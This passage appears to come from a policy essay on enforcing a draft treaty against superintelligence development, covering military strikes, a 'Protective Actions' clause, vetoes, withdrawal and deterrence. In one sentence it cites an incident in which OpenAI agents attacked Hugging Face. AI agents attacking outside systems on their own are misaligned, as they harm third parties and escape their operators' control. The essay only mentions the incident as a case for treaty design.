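Iran had several sites, trained staff and a stock of enriched uranium. A 12-day Israeli and American campaign in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The strikes probably delayed enrichment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?* notes that Iran repaired several missile sites quickly but made slower progress on its nuclear sites.

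The attacks also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. Before the attacks, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). A new war that month brought more strikes on nuclear sites, but the IAEA estimates that Iran still has enough uranium for up to ten bombs (Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*).

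Iran has declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but has not let inspectors in. They do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

It is too early to tell whether the attacks will make Iran more intent on building a nuclear weapon. Before them, American intelligence believed Iran had decided not to resume work on one. Piotrowski (2026), in *Issues of Iran’s Highly Enriched Uranium*, thinks Iran's leaders now have to choose between limiting the nuclear programme and resuming work on a weapon.

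These three cases suggest that strikes can delay a project that depends on a few known sites, but are less effective against a country with trained people, hidden material and a strong motive to continue. AI data centres are easier targets than buried enrichment plants because they are large, fragile and dependent on outside power. If a violator could not replace the chips, destroying them might delay it for years. But its staff could copy the model's weights and training code and move them elsewhere before an attack, far more easily than Iran could move uranium. A strike might also halt inspections at every other site in the country, as it did for a time in Iran. Iraq, Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

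### The draft treaty's clause on force

Article XII of the draft treaty permits "Protective Actions" against anyone, whether or not they are party to the treaty, who is developing superintelligence or is about to. A government could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy a data centre if it had credible evidence and the action was necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

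Scher and colleagues would require the attacker to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It would have to avoid harming civilians where practical and end the attack once the threat was over. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The executive council would review the attack afterwards. The other parties would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression or retaliate against it.

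The legal basis for enforcing the treaty by force is doubtful. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it lets a state strike first. States that join the treaty could consent to being attacked under its rules, but that consent would not cover states outside it.

The more serious objection is that the clause could start a nuclear war. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book the earlier draft accompanies, wrote in TIME in 2023 that nuclear-armed countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, Chinese leaders would not know whether a larger attack would follow, and they might fear losing the ability to retaliate if they waited.

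Scher and colleagues reply that governments will defend themselves whatever a treaty contains, so it is safer for the treaty to state when force is acceptable. They think the threat of force is needed to deter leaders who wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the agreement is meant to prevent military conflict by giving frightened governments other options, including inspections and a way to settle disputes.

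This reasonably answers the fear that a treaty would create a new danger, since the danger exists without one. It is less convincing about what would happen after an attack, because the promise not to retaliate matters most when the target has already broken the treaty, and such a state is the least likely to keep that promise.

The case for attacking a nuclear power depends heavily on how dangerous its project is. Suppose a strike has an even chance of stopping the project and a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people. The strike would then kill an expected 50 million people. If the project has a 10% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people, the strike saves an expected 415 million. If the chance is 1%, it saves about 42 million and does more harm than good. The result is the same if the risk is 10% but the project has only a one-in-ten chance of existing. These numbers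 are illustrative, but they show how much certainty a leader would need before attacking.

### Vetoes, withdrawal and states outside the treaty

Countries with a Security Council veto can shield others as well as themselves, as Russia did for Syria. No country has a veto at the IAEA, so a November 2025 resolution telling Iran to comply with its obligations passed although China and Russia voted against it (Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). But a year later, inspectors still had no access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites.

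Article XII of the draft treaty lets any party act on its own evidence, so the American and Chinese vetoes would not prevent a response. But the vetoes would apply to the council's later review, so either country could block a finding that its own attack had been unjustified. The review would therefore restrain small states more than the two countries most able to start a war. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains almost the same clause on force but would leave the review to a majority vote.

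Even after a state had lawfully withdrawn, having served its 12 months' notice and given up its large clusters, the other parties could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent. The UN imposed them after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they failed.

The notice period could still give the other states time to act. If a departing state had to hand over its chips by, say, the third month, a refusal would be obvious early, and the others could respond while inspectors still knew where the chips were. A deadline at the end of the year would let the state keep its chips until the day it left.

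Countries that never join the treaty are not bound by it, but its parties can still refuse to sell them chips. This is probably the strongest form of enforcement in the draft, though it would be much weaker against a country that could make its own chips or had bought large numbers before the treaty began.

### A company acting without its government

A company is easier to stop than a state because its own government can send the police, cut the power, freeze its bank accounts and seize its computers, possibly within a day. It is harder for other countries to know whether that government wants to stop the company. A state might secretly approve of a project and blame the company when inspectors find it.

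A treaty could test this by giving the government a short deadline to shut the site down and let foreign inspectors confirm it. An honest government would have good reason to comply. If the government missed the deadline, the other parties to the treaty could hold it responsible for the breach. This rule would also help when nobody had ordered the breach, as with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

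### Evidence that leaders would rather not act on

Evidence of a violation is rarely conclusive, and acting on it has immediate drawbacks for a leader. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. In 1998 the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan and could not persuade critics that the factory had made weapons. Many allies came to distrust American evidence. But Roberts points out that some governments find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to impose penalties.

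Countries also care less about violations that do not threaten them. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. Superintelligence might threaten every country, which should make a coalition easier to form, but only among governments that believe the danger is real.

The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by putting the burden of proof on the owner of the chips, who must switch off a data centre if inspectors cannot verify what it is being used for. A government could accept a shutdown without admitting guilt, and leaders would not have to choose between doing nothing and starting a crisis.

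Responding automatically would mean acting on more false alarms. If inspectors monitored 3,000 data centres, and each centre had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a given month, there would be about three false alarms a month. Shutting a data centre for a few days each time would be tolerable, but an air strike each time would be disastrous, so automatic responses have to be mild and easy to reverse.

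### Which violators could be stopped

| Violator | Most useful response | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Company defying its own government | Police, power cuts and seizure of chips | Could be stopped |
| Country without nuclear weapons that imports its chips | Chip embargo and sanctions, with force as a last resort | Could be stopped if others act early |
| Country without nuclear weapons that has hidden a large stock of chips | Sabotage, sanctions, possibly strikes | Could be delayed, perhaps long enough to stop it |
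| Smaller nuclear power | Chip embargo and sabotage | Could be slowed, but otherwise only deterred |
| United States or China, slow covert project | Exposure, sabotage and a rival programme | Could only be deterred |
| United States or China, explosion on declared machines | Chip locks installed in advance | Could only be deterred, unless the locks work |

A country can be deterred only if cheating leaves it worse off. The main threat against the United States or China is that the other would resume its own AI development. Iklé called such responses "restorative", because they return both sides to where they would have been without the agreement. He doubted that they would deter much, because a cheat who gets caught is no worse off than before and one who escapes detection wins. He summed this up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Mutually assured compute destruction has the same weakness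 if it only removes the computing power that the two countries added under the deal.

Iklé thought the injured country had to be visibly ready to spend more on its armed forces and accept a sharper military rivalry. For AI, that would mean a country keeping chips, staff and plans ready so that it could overtake one that cheated. Such a reserve would make cheating less attractive, but it would also let the country that kept it break out of the treaty faster, and its rival would want one too.
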